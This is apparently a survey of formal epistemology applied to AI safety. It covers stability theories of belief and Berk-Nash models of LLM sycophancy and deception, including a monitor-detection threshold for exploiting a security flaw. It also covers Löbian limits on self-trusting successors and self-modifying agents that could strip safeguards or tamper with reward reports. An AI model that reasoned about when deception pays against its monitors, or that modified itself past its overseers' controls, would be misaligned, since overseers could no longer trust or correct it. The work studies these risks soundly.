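The open sets of Baltag and colleagues represent evidence that someone already has. They can also represent evidence that someone could obtain. In the logic of knowledge and effort, which Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh introduced and Georgatos (1993), in *Modal Logics of Topological Spaces*, extended to topological spaces, one evaluates statements at a pair (x, U). Here x is the actual state, and U is the set of states that the observations so far have left open. Kφ means that φ holds throughout U. Further effort replaces U by a smaller open set that still contains x, and ◇φ means that some such effort would make φ true. For a plain fact φ, the formula

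φ → ◇Kφ

is valid exactly if φ is an open set. "Open" therefore means that whenever φ is true, further observation could establish it.

Georgatos gives the example of a policeman whose device measures speed with an error of up to 1 km/h, on a road with a limit of 80. A car is travelling at 79.5, and the device shows 79.2. The policeman knows only that the speed lies between 78.2 and 80.2, so he can't tell whether the car is within the limit. A more accurate device could show that it is. But if the car is travelling at exactly 80, every open interval around its speed contains speeds above the limit, so no measurement can show whether the car is within it.

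The same applies to the pausing agent. If it pauses at scores of 0.6 or above, the set of scores at which it acts is open, so whenever it acts, a sufficiently accurate instrument can confirm that the score was below 0.6. If it pauses only above 0.6, it also acts at exactly 0.6, where no instrument with any error can confirm that the score was not above the threshold. This is another reason to prefer the first rule, which is more cautious.

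The distinction matters more for behaviour over time. Georgatos describes a machine that prints the values of a function one by one and has so far printed 1, 1, 1. No finite sequence of 1s can establish that the function is 1 everywhere, but a single 0 would refute it. The claim "the agent never acts without approval" is similar if the agent runs indefinitely, because any finite number of steps can be checked, but no finite log covers them all. The opposite claim, that the agent acts without approval at some point, is an open set. Testing could therefore establish that such an agent is unsafe, but never that it is safe. Any verdict of safety goes beyond the evidence, so the inspector needs some way to decide how far to trust it.

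### Leitgeb's stability theory

Topological belief is a poor guide to how far to trust a verdict, because a set can be open and dense but very improbable. Tiny intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1 can form such a set. If every open interval of scores counted as evidence, an inspector would believe that the score lies in one of these tiny intervals, although the chance of that can be less than 1% when scores are spread evenly.

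Several theories therefore combine stability with probability. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, replace safe belief with a degree of safety. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps belief as a yes-or-no matter but ties it to probabilities that stay high. The philosopher Julia Staffel lists the three assumptions that Leitgeb wants to reconcile:

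1. A rational person's beliefs are consistent, and anyone who believes two claims also believes their conjunction.
2. Their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability.
3. They believe a claim exactly if its probability reaches some threshold above one half.

The trouble comes from fixing the threshold in advance. Suppose that the inspector assigns these probabilities:

| State | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
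|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the inspector would believe "not w₂" (0.78), "not w₃" (0.80) and "not w₄" (0.90). Together these beliefs imply w₁, which is more likely false than true. This is a small version of the lottery paradox.

Leitgeb calls a proposition stable if its probability stays above one half on any evidence that is consistent with it and has positive probability. Suppose there are finitely many states, and a proposition X isn't certain but every state in it has positive probability. Then X is stable exactly if each state in X is more probable than all the states outside X put together. This is because the strongest evidence against X rules out every state in X except the least likely one, and leaves all the states outside X.

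| Proposition | Probability | Worst evidence consistent with it | Probability on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.48 | none needed | 0.48 |
| w₁ or w₂ | 0.70 | not w₁ | 0.42 |
| w₁, w₂ or w₃ | 0.90 | w₃ or w₄ | 0.67 |

"Nobody needs the files, or there is a backup" has a probability of 0.70, which falls to 0.22/0.52, or 0.42, when the inspector learns that someone needs the files. "Deletion does no harm" has a probability of 0.90, which falls only to 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, even if the inspector learns that someone needs the files and that there is no backup. It is the only stable proposition here apart from those with probability 1.

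A person then believes exactly the consequences of some stable proposition. If the inspector chooses "deletion does no harm", the threshold is its probability, 0.90. Only that proposition and the set of all four states reach 0.90, so the inspector believes no other claim. The three assumptions are therefore compatible, provided that the threshold depends on the probabilities.

The theory also determines a plausibility order, because one of any two stable propositions that aren't certain must contain the other. If neither did, each would contain a state outside the other, and each of these two states would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. In the example, the order puts w₁, w₂ and w₃ together at the top and w₄ below them. Ranking the states by probability alone would put w₁ alone at the top, and the inspector would believe something with a probability of only 0.48.

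A safe belief survives all true evidence, so whether a belief is safe depends on the actual state. Under Leitgeb's condition, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above one half on all evidence consistent with it. This condition does not depend on the actual state, so the inspector can check it from a list of probabilities alone. If a stable proposition is true, all true evidence is consistent with it, so no true evidence can lower its probability to one half or below.

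### How finely should one divide the possibilities?

The main objection to the theory is that its verdicts depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose that w₃ covers two cases: a current program could rebuild the files (probability 0.12), or only an old one could (probability 0.08). If the inspector treats these as separate states, "deletion does no harm" still has a probability of 0.90, but it is no longer stable. Its probability falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, if the inspector learns that someone needs the files, that there is no backup and that the current program won't work. The only stable proposition with a probability below 1 now has a probability of 0.92 and rules out only the case of the old program. Since it leaves w₄ open, the inspector can no longer believe, under the theory, that deletion is harmless.

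Dividing w₄ into different kinds of harm would have changed nothing, because only the total probability outside the proposition matters. If harm has a probability of 1%, the safety judgment is stable only if each harmless state has a probability above 1%, so there can be at most 98 harmless states. If scores are continuous and no single score has a positive probability, only propositions with probability 1 are stable. Hornischer proposes developing Leitgeb's theory into a probabilistic account of stable behaviour in AI systems. Applying such an account to the pausing agent with normally distributed noise on its score would require rounding the scores first, and the result would depend on the rounding.

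Dividing the possibilities coarsely makes it too easy for a judgment to qualify as a belief. If an inspector distinguishes only "harm" from "no harm", the more probable of the two is always stable, so "no harm" would qualify as a belief even with a probability of 0.51.

Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how the possibilities are divided and argues that this is reasonable. In his view, people hold beliefs in a context, which determines the possibilities they distinguish. Someone who asks whether ticket 7 will win a large lottery distinguishes two possibilities and can reasonably believe that it will lose. If they ask instead which ticket will win, they distinguish one possibility per ticket and cannot reasonably believe of any ticket that it will lose. The paradox arises only when someone combines beliefs from different contexts.

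This is a plausible account of how people talk about lotteries, but it gives an inspector too much freedom. A developer who wants a favourable verdict could merge harmless possibilities until "no harm" became stable. One safeguard would be to choose the division before assigning probabilities, and to separate any two possibilities that a foreseeable test could tell apart. If a test of the current program is planned, merging the two cases of w₃ hides the evidence that could overturn the verdict. The drawback is that careful inspectors, who can foresee many tests, will rarely find any uncertain verdict stable.

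### Other objections to the theory

A threshold of one half is low when mistakes can do serious harm. The inspector still believes that deletion is harmless after learning that someone needs the files and that there is no backup, although the probability of permanent loss is then one in three. With a higher threshold r, each state in the proposition must be more than r/(1 − r) times as probable as all the states outside it combined. For r = 0.9, this factor is 9. If the chance of harm is 10%, each harmless state would need a probability above 0.90, which is impossible because the harmless states total only 0.90. Even with a 1% chance of harm, there could be at most ten harmless states, since each would need a probability above 0.09.

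Staffel also objects that the theory permits outright belief that a lottery ticket will lose, and belief on purely statistical grounds, if the possibilities are divided coarsely enough. Many philosophers consider both irrational. If 90% of similar deletions have been harmless, an inspector who distinguishes only two possibilities could believe that this one is harmless without looking at the files. Staffel argues that a defender of the theory must either stop claiming that it describes ordinary belief or add conditions, which would then provide the whole explanation.

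Learning something that one already believes can also produce surprising new beliefs. Suppose the inspector learns for certain that deletion does no harm. The probability of w₁ rises from 0.48 to 0.48/0.90, or about 0.53, so w₁ becomes stable. An inspector who always adopts the strongest stable proposition now believes that nobody needs the files. This cannot happen in AGM, where new information can add only beliefs that follow from it and the old beliefs together. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved that no well-behaved rule for turning probabilities into beliefs fits both AGM and ordinary conditioning on evidence.

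Staffel notes that Leitgeb leaves open whether a person must adopt the strongest stable proposition, so the inspector could keep the old belief. This is always possible, because the conjunction of a stable proposition and evidence consistent with it is also stable after conditioning on that evidence. But then the probabilities alone no longer determine what the inspector believes.

### When should a safety judgment change?

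The stability that protects a true judgment also makes a false one harder to correct. Suppose that the actual state is w₄, where deletion would destroy the files. The inspector with the four probabilities believes that deletion does no harm, and this belief is stable. The inspector will still hold it after learning that someone needs the files, and after then learning that there is no backup, and will give it up only when the evidence has ruled out every harmless possibility. Ann has the same weakness, because she ranks w₄ last. This ranking makes her belief that deletion does no harm safe whenever it is true, but it also makes her the last to notice when it is false. Ben, who would wrongly raise the alarm in w₂, would be right to raise it in w₄ on the same evidence.

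Whether Ann's order or Ben's is better depends on how much worse it is to lose the files than to delay a harmless deletion because of a false alarm. If losing the files is twenty times as bad as a harmless deletion is good, deletion is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 1/21, or about 5%. At 10%, the agent should wait for approval, even though the inspector stably believes that deletion is harmless. The agent's designer therefore most needs to know the probability of harm and how far foreseeable evidence could raise it, which an inspector who reports only a verdict leaves out.

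It can also be right to give up a true judgment. Loretta cannot know that the letter contains a slip, so it would be unreasonable for her to ignore it. Likewise, it is sensible for an inspector who receives a credible report of harm to withdraw the verdict until someone has checked the report, even if the report later turns out to be misleading. A rule that protected true verdicts from such reports would also protect false ones, because the inspector cannot tell which verdicts are true when the report arrives.

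All of this assumes that the facts stay the same while the evidence accumulates. Van Benthem and Smets mention that some researchers reserve the word "update" for belief change in a changing world. If developers retrain an agent, a hundred clean test runs from before the retraining are evidence about a different system. Keeping the same verdict after learning of the retraining is a mistake unless something connects the old behaviour with the new, such as a bound on how far retraining can move the threshold. A judgment's survival also means little if the evidence that could overturn it never reaches the person or agent who holds it.

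## Can an agent keep an unsafe judgment however much it learns?

An agent that acts on its judgments partly determines what it will observe, unlike Ann, Ben and the other inspectors, who received evidence regardless of what they believed. If the pausing agent always asks before deleting files, it never sees what happens when it deletes them without asking, so it can remain mistaken about that risk indefinitely. Economists have studied such situations since the 1970s, and researchers have recently applied their results to language models.

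### Missing data and missing hypotheses

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a belief can stay wrong. First, the agent may lack data about actions it never takes. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium if the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Second, the agent's model may be misspecified, meaning that it doesn't consider the true hypothesis. More data then only helps it choose among wrong hypotheses.

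Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As the tosses accumulate, Bayesian updating makes this person almost certain that the chance is 0.6. The belief settles on the hypothesis with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. It is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next best.

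### Berk-Nash equilibrium and rationalizability

The coin falls the same way whatever the person believes. To cover agents whose actions affect the data, Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium by two conditions:

- The agent believes only the hypotheses that fit best among those it considers. The outcomes of each action count in proportion to how often the agent takes it.
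- Given these beliefs, no other strategy has a higher expected reward.

An action the agent never takes has no weight, so the data don't limit beliefs about it beyond the limits built into the model.

One example is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. But the instructor's model leaves out this regression to the mean. Since criticism mostly follows bad performances, it seems to help, and praise seems to do harm. The instructor therefore criticises too much, and the results keep seeming to support this policy.

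If an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, although learning doesn't lead to every such equilibrium. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) uses a weaker notion for behaviour that may never settle. The procedure starts with all the actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits data from a mixture of the remaining actions. This step is repeated until no more actions are removed, and the actions left are the rationalizable ones. They include every action that the agent takes infinitely often, but the agent need not keep taking every rationalizable action.

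### Agreeing with users who are wrong

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. Its first example is a language model that tries to win a user's approval, either by agreeing with the user's false claim or by correcting it. Each of the model's hypotheses says that agreeing wins approval with some probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so no hypothesis allows for users who usually approve of both.

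Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. If the model always agrees, the best fit is θ = 0.6, which predicts approval for only 40% of corrections, so the model goes on agreeing. If it always corrects, the best fit is θ = 0.1, which predicts approval for only 10% of agreements, so it goes on correcting. Both policies are therefore equilibria. If users instead approve of only 30% of either response, whichever one the model gives looks worse than the alternative, so neither policy can persist alone.

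Correcting is the only rationalizable action when users approve of more than half of the corrections and less than half of the agreements. If the model were correct, users would only need to approve of corrections more often than agreements. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluency in place of agreement.

### The threshold for deception

In their model of deception, an agent repeatedly chooses between a deceptive action and an honest one. Honesty has a known reward V_H. Deception earns V_S if it succeeds and V_F if a monitor catches it, where V_S > V_H > V_F. The agent knows these rewards but not the chance of detection. If it believes that this chance is θ, it expects (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F from deception. This equals V_H at the critical threshold

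p_critical = (V_S − V_H)/(V_S − V_F).

In the experiments, exploiting a security weakness earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the monitor catches it, and reporting the weakness earns 10. If θ is the chance of detection, exploiting earns 100 − 200θ on average, which exceeds 10 when θ is below 0.45. If the true chance of detection is 0.6, exploiting earns −20 on average, so reporting is better.

The agent's behaviour depends on which values of θ it considers possible. Xu and colleagues assume that these values form an interval. Once the agent has exploited often enough, it believes that θ is the value in the interval closest to 0.6.

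| Values considered | Belief after many exploits | Expected value of exploiting | Equilibrium | Rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.1 | 80 | exploit | exploit |
| 0.1 to 0.6 (conflicted) | 0.6 | −20 | report | both |
| 0.9 to 1 (pessimistic) | 0.9 | −80 | report | report |

The overconfident agent observes that the monitor catches it in 60% of attempts, but the highest catch rate it considers possible is 10%, so it carries on. Xu and colleagues call this locked-in deception. The pessimistic agent never considers exploiting worthwhile, and they call this robust safety.

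They call the conflicted agent's situation brittle alignment. If this agent believes the chance of detection is 0.5, it reports, learns nothing about detection, and has no reason to change its mind. But a belief of 0.2 would fit its observations equally well and would make exploiting look worthwhile. Its honesty therefore depends on a belief that its experience doesn't support.

An agent that remembers everything eventually stops exploiting for good, although a single exploit may already have done serious harm. Every exploit adds evidence about detection, and reporting never removes any. If the agent exploited infinitely often, its belief would approach 0.6, and exploiting would no longer be its best choice. Xu and colleagues define a system as safe only if no unsafe action is rationalizable. The conflicted agent fails this test even though its unsafe behaviour doesn't last.

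### What can incentives change?

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the set of rationalizable actions doesn't depend on the exact chance of detection, as long as it is above the threshold. A chance of 0.5 or 0.99 instead of 0.6 would leave the last two columns of the table unchanged. Below 0.45, the rationalizable actions are still the same, but exploiting becomes a second equilibrium for the conflicted agent, because what it learns justifies continuing to exploit.

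They conclude that better monitoring can't guarantee honesty unless the agent's beliefs are pessimistic enough. This holds for the overconfident agent, but not for incentives in general, because the threshold depends on the rewards. If the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold falls to 90/1,100, or about 0.08. At its highest belief of 0.1, the overconfident agent now expects −10 from exploiting, so it switches to reporting after enough attempts. For the conflicted agent, 0.1 is the lowest belief, so exploiting is no longer rationalizable.

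A small change in the limits of the interval can also change the outcome. An agent whose highest possible belief is 0.44 always values exploiting at 12 or more, so it never stops. If the limit is 0.46, the agent values exploiting at only 8 once it has learned, and it stops. Behaviour that is stable under changes in the environment can therefore still change when the agent itself is slightly different.

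### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They listed the model's last ten choices and their rewards in each prompt instead of retraining the model. Each run lasted 50 steps.

In the first experiment, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose either to agree or to correct the user. The researchers varied the two approval rates over a 10-by-10 grid and ran each combination ten times. The typical rate of agreement in the last ten steps was close to zero where theory predicts only honesty. The models almost always agreed where theory predicts only agreement. Results varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

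These patterns fit the theory, but the frequent switching is weak evidence for it. A model with no hypothesis about users would also switch often if it repeated a choice after approval, switched after disapproval, and rarely received approval.

The second experiment used the security game, with eleven detection rates from 0 to 1 and ten runs at each rate. System prompts set the models' beliefs. Overconfident models exploited almost every time, even when detection was certain, and pessimistic models almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Conflicted models exploited less as detection became more likely, but often didn't stop completely when the detection rate was above 0.45.

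Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that beliefs, not the real risk, determine safety. But the prompts prescribed much of the result. The overconfident model was told to act as a hacker who puts the risk below 10%, and its prompt included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic model's prompt made safety its highest priority, so it set the model's goals as well as its beliefs. The results show that the models followed these instructions despite contrary rewards, but not that a model would acquire such beliefs in training or be unable to give them up.

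The short history may explain why the conflicted models kept exploiting. Their prompt told them to estimate the risk from the observed frequency and keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose a model exploits whenever its history contains no exploit, and the monitor always catches it. After each exploit, the model reports for ten steps, until the failure disappears from the prompt, and then exploits again. It would exploit once every eleven steps however long the experiment ran.

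### Do language models learn this way?

Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models learn from examples in a prompt roughly as a Bayesian would. Even if they do, the theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit, and ten remembered steps are far from that limit. The theorems also concern a single choice that the agent faces repeatedly. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends Berk-Nash equilibrium to settings in which actions affect later situations, as they do in the shutdown models, but Xu and colleagues don't use this extension.

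Training may work differently, because a method that makes an action more or less likely according to its rewards needs no estimate of the detection risk. As long as the agent kept trying both actions, it would tend to switch from exploiting, which earns −20 on average, to reporting, which earns 10.

Locked-in deception also requires the agent to give the truth a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the true chance of detection is 0.6, but an agent is almost certain that it is 0.1 and gives 0.6 a probability of only one in a million. After about twenty exploits, the evidence will typically have raised the agent's average estimate above 0.45, and the agent will stop exploiting. In a short test, an agent that gives the truth a tiny probability can therefore look the same as one that gives it zero. Telling them apart would require a longer test, with a full history and no instruction to ignore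 failures.

### Exploration and outside information

More exploration doesn't help the overconfident agent, because it already has plenty of data about exploiting. The conflicted agent could learn the risk by experimenting, but the experiment would be the unsafe action itself.

Enough exploration can help the model that agrees with users. Suppose users approve 60% of the time when the model agrees with them and 90% of the time when it corrects them, and it corrects them in 10% of cases. The best fit is then θ = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so agreeing still looks better. θ falls below 0.5 only if the model corrects users in more than 20% of cases. A model with a separate parameter for each response could learn the 90% approval rate from a modest number of corrections.

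Outside information can replace dangerous experiments. If the conflicted agent received reliable records of how often the monitor had caught other agents, it could learn that exploiting would leave it worse off without trying it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who suspect that all their hypotheses may be wrong. It proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of action combinations that can persist, whereas stronger aversion to uncertainty has no such consistent effect.

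The overconfident agent lacks that suspicion. If the chance of detection were really 0.1, the monitor would catch six or more of ten exploits in only about one of every 6,800 such series. An agent that checked whether its best hypothesis fitted the data at all would soon have reason to look for others.

Replacing the agent with a successor may not correct the error. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's model (*Which misspecifications persist*, 2023), each generation fits its hypotheses to the data the previous one produced. When all agents share the same model, the steady states are again the Berk-Nash equilibria. A new system that learns from its predecessor's logs can therefore inherit the error if it considers only the same hypotheses.

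### Can the same mechanism protect a safe judgment?

Xu and colleagues propose using the trap for safety by designing agents that can't believe deception is likely to succeed. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessment module that never outputs a detection risk below some minimum, training on many examples of failure and caution, or removing the parts of a network that represent low risk. Their experiments tested only prompts, so we don't yet know whether any of these methods would work.

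A safe judgment is in one way easier to preserve than an unsafe one. The overconfident agent keeps collecting evidence against its belief, so it stays wrong only if its model excludes the truth. An agent that reports collects no evidence about detection, so it keeps reporting if its average estimate of the chance of detection starts above 0.45. But if it learns from a reliable source that the real chance is 0.2, and its model allows that value, it will start to exploit.

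Excluding such values protects against this information, but only for a limited range of rewards. The pessimistic agent believes the probability of detection is at least 0.9. If a successful exploit earned 10,000 instead of 100, the agent's expected reward from exploiting would be 910 at a probability of 0.9, and the unsafe action would be rationalizable again. With the other rewards unchanged, the protection fails once success is worth more than 1,000. A designer who sets a minimum for the risk estimate must therefore also know the largest reward the agent could expect.

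The restriction has drawbacks even when it works. An agent that can't represent a low chance of detection would judge security systems poorly, because it would overestimate how well a weak monitor works. Its honesty would also still depend on expecting punishment. If it valued an honest report more than a successful exploit, it would report honestly however likely it thought detection was, without needing a false belief.

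## Does a safety criterion survive when an agent changes itself?

An agent that can edit its own program could remove any safeguard its designers built in, such as a minimum for its risk estimates, so they would like it to have no reason to do so. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

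An agent that acts only on proofs of safety has trouble approving even a copy of itself that follows exactly the same safety rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Such a copy should be the easiest successor to approve, since no other successor is as similar to the original if the state is the agent's design.

### What the agent must prove about its successor

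Suppose the pausing agent acts without approval only if it can prove, from a theory T, that the action does no harm. T contains arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent is considering a successor that runs on a faster computer and follows the same rule with the same T. Installing the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that it will never do harm.

It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a faster successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" therefore requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict. The agent has to argue from the rule instead. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action harmless, so it needs the following principle:

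If T proves that an action is harmless, then the action is harmless.

T cannot prove this, even though it looks obvious. Suppose one possible action is wiping the database, which T proves is harmful. The successor would wipe the database only if T also proved it harmless, which would make T inconsistent. To rule this out, the agent must prove within T that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) draws the same conclusion about any sufficiently strong reasoner that proves "if I prove a contradiction, then it is true".

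Löb's theorem extends this result to every statement φ. If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, where Prov(φ) means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ, constructed with Gödel's methods, that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, then it proves Prov(ψ) → φ. It also proves Prov(ψ), because a theory with enough arithmetic can confirm its own proofs. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
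2. By assumption, T proves Prov(φ) → φ, so it proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore Prov(ψ). Together with step 2, this gives φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that wiping the database is harmless.

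The agent needs a principle with the same form as Factivity, □φ → φ, but with □ read as "T proves" instead of "the system stably shows". Factivity was the least controversial of Hornischer's four principles, and this version is also true if T proves only truths. But the agent may act only on what T proves, and T cannot prove this principle about itself.

### A weaker theory for each successor

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If T₀ proves only truths, so does every theory in the series. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that a successor restricted to proofs in T₄ will do no harm, and that successor can approve one that uses T₃.

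This series ends after five replacements because each successor uses up one theory, much as each further □ used up another 0.05 of the pausing agent's margin. An agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another agent that relies on T₀, even if the only change is a faster computer. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred replacements, but the designer still has to fix a limit in advance.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, even as its hardware gets faster and its software improves. T₅ proves that T₄ is consistent, but T₄ does not, so an agent may have to reject a safe action that its predecessor would have approved.

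*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) looks for a solution in a much simpler setting. It describes a program that accepts successors it can prove safe but cannot prove that it is safe itself, then makes a small change to the rule so that the program also accepts itself.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Step 1 of the proof relies on the fact that combining two proved statements gives another proved statement, but combining two highly probable statements can give one that is not highly probable. The theorem's failure removes an objection to self-trust, but a reasoner still needs some way to assess its own probabilities.

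In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a reasoner can make statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. They required that, for all numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner thus knows each of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. For example, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G. If P(G) were above 0.5, it would be certain that G is false. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5. Requiring exact knowledge would be contradictory, because the reasoner would then know that P(G) is 0.5 and conclude that G is false.

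MIRI hosted the work, and its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. However, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* stresses that the proof shows such probabilities exist, not how to compute them. The requirement also concerns whether a reasoner knows its own probabilities, not whether they are accurate. A reasoner could know that it gives "deletion does no harm" a probability of about 0.99 and still be badly wrong about the deletion.

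### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a reasoner that is computable, at least in principle, and trusts its own later beliefs. This reasoner, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer and processes more proofs. By definition, if its probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

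It follows that the inductor's expectations today match, in the long run, what it expects to expect later. It would not go on predicting that tomorrow it will find deletion riskier than it does today, because a bettor could exploit the difference. The self-trust theorem goes further. For a statement φ and a threshold p,

Eₙ(φ · I) ≳ p · Eₙ(I).

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The function I indicates whether the inductor's probability for φ on some chosen later day exceeds p. It is 0 when that probability is at most p, rises linearly to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right tends to 0 as n grows.

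Suppose p = 0.9, δ = 0.02, and φ is "deletion does no harm". The inductor thinks its later probability for φ is equally likely to be above 0.92 or below 0.90. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to "deletion does no harm, and I will be confident of this". In other words, it already expects that if it later becomes more than 90% confident in φ, it will be right at least about 90% of the time.

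Because I rises gradually, it excludes sentences like G, which would exploit an exact threshold. A later probability of 0.91 gets half weight, so a tiny change in that probability makes only a small difference.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the inductor is trustworthy on any particular day, because it gives no date by which the shortfall becomes small. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem applies to later beliefs of the same inductor, not those of a successor with a different design, and it doesn't specify how an agent should act on the beliefs it covers.

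### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. Each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy or utility function it will use next. The agents can make any modification at any time.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, and its present utility function assigns 0.8 per step to its careful work. The agent could replace this function with one that always assigns 1. Its later actions would then be arbitrary and would score 0.2 per step under the original function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent that value this replacement differently.

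| Agent | Judges later steps by | Predicts later actions from | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | either policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have then | 8 | 2.6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the switch because it will be satisfied with anything afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the switch because it expects to go on working carefully whatever it does to itself, so it could also damage its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its function, because it foresees how its behaviour would change and judges the change by its present goal.

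In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever. A hedonistic agent would enter the command, but a realistic agent would not, because its later self would no longer try to win. The realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win, since that changes only what the agent observes and not its utility function.

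Their theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would choose a worse action after some possible observation would lower the agent's current expected utility, because that observation has a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent would not change its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues note that his result also covers ignorant agents, which under this assumption avoid modifying themselves only because they see nothing to gain. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way and still shows that the realistic agent's modifications are harmless.

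The theorem covers every sequence of observations but only the actions the agent chooses. It therefore doesn't rule out a new policy that behaves badly after an action the agent would never choose, such as one caused by a hardware fault.

It also assumes exact optimality. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing all utility from the hundredth step onwards reduces the discounted total by less than 0.0003 out of a possible 10, so an agent that is only very nearly optimal might accept a successor that works well for a hundred steps and then fails completely.

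### Decision rules that approve of themselves

An agent with a stable goal may still want to replace the rule it uses to pursue that goal. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent disposed to pay has an expected gain of $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides based on its current information refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay on heads. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment does not respond to the agent's modifications.

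Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself. One version chooses its whole policy at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it thinks, this version never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

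Another version chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to choose both actions together.

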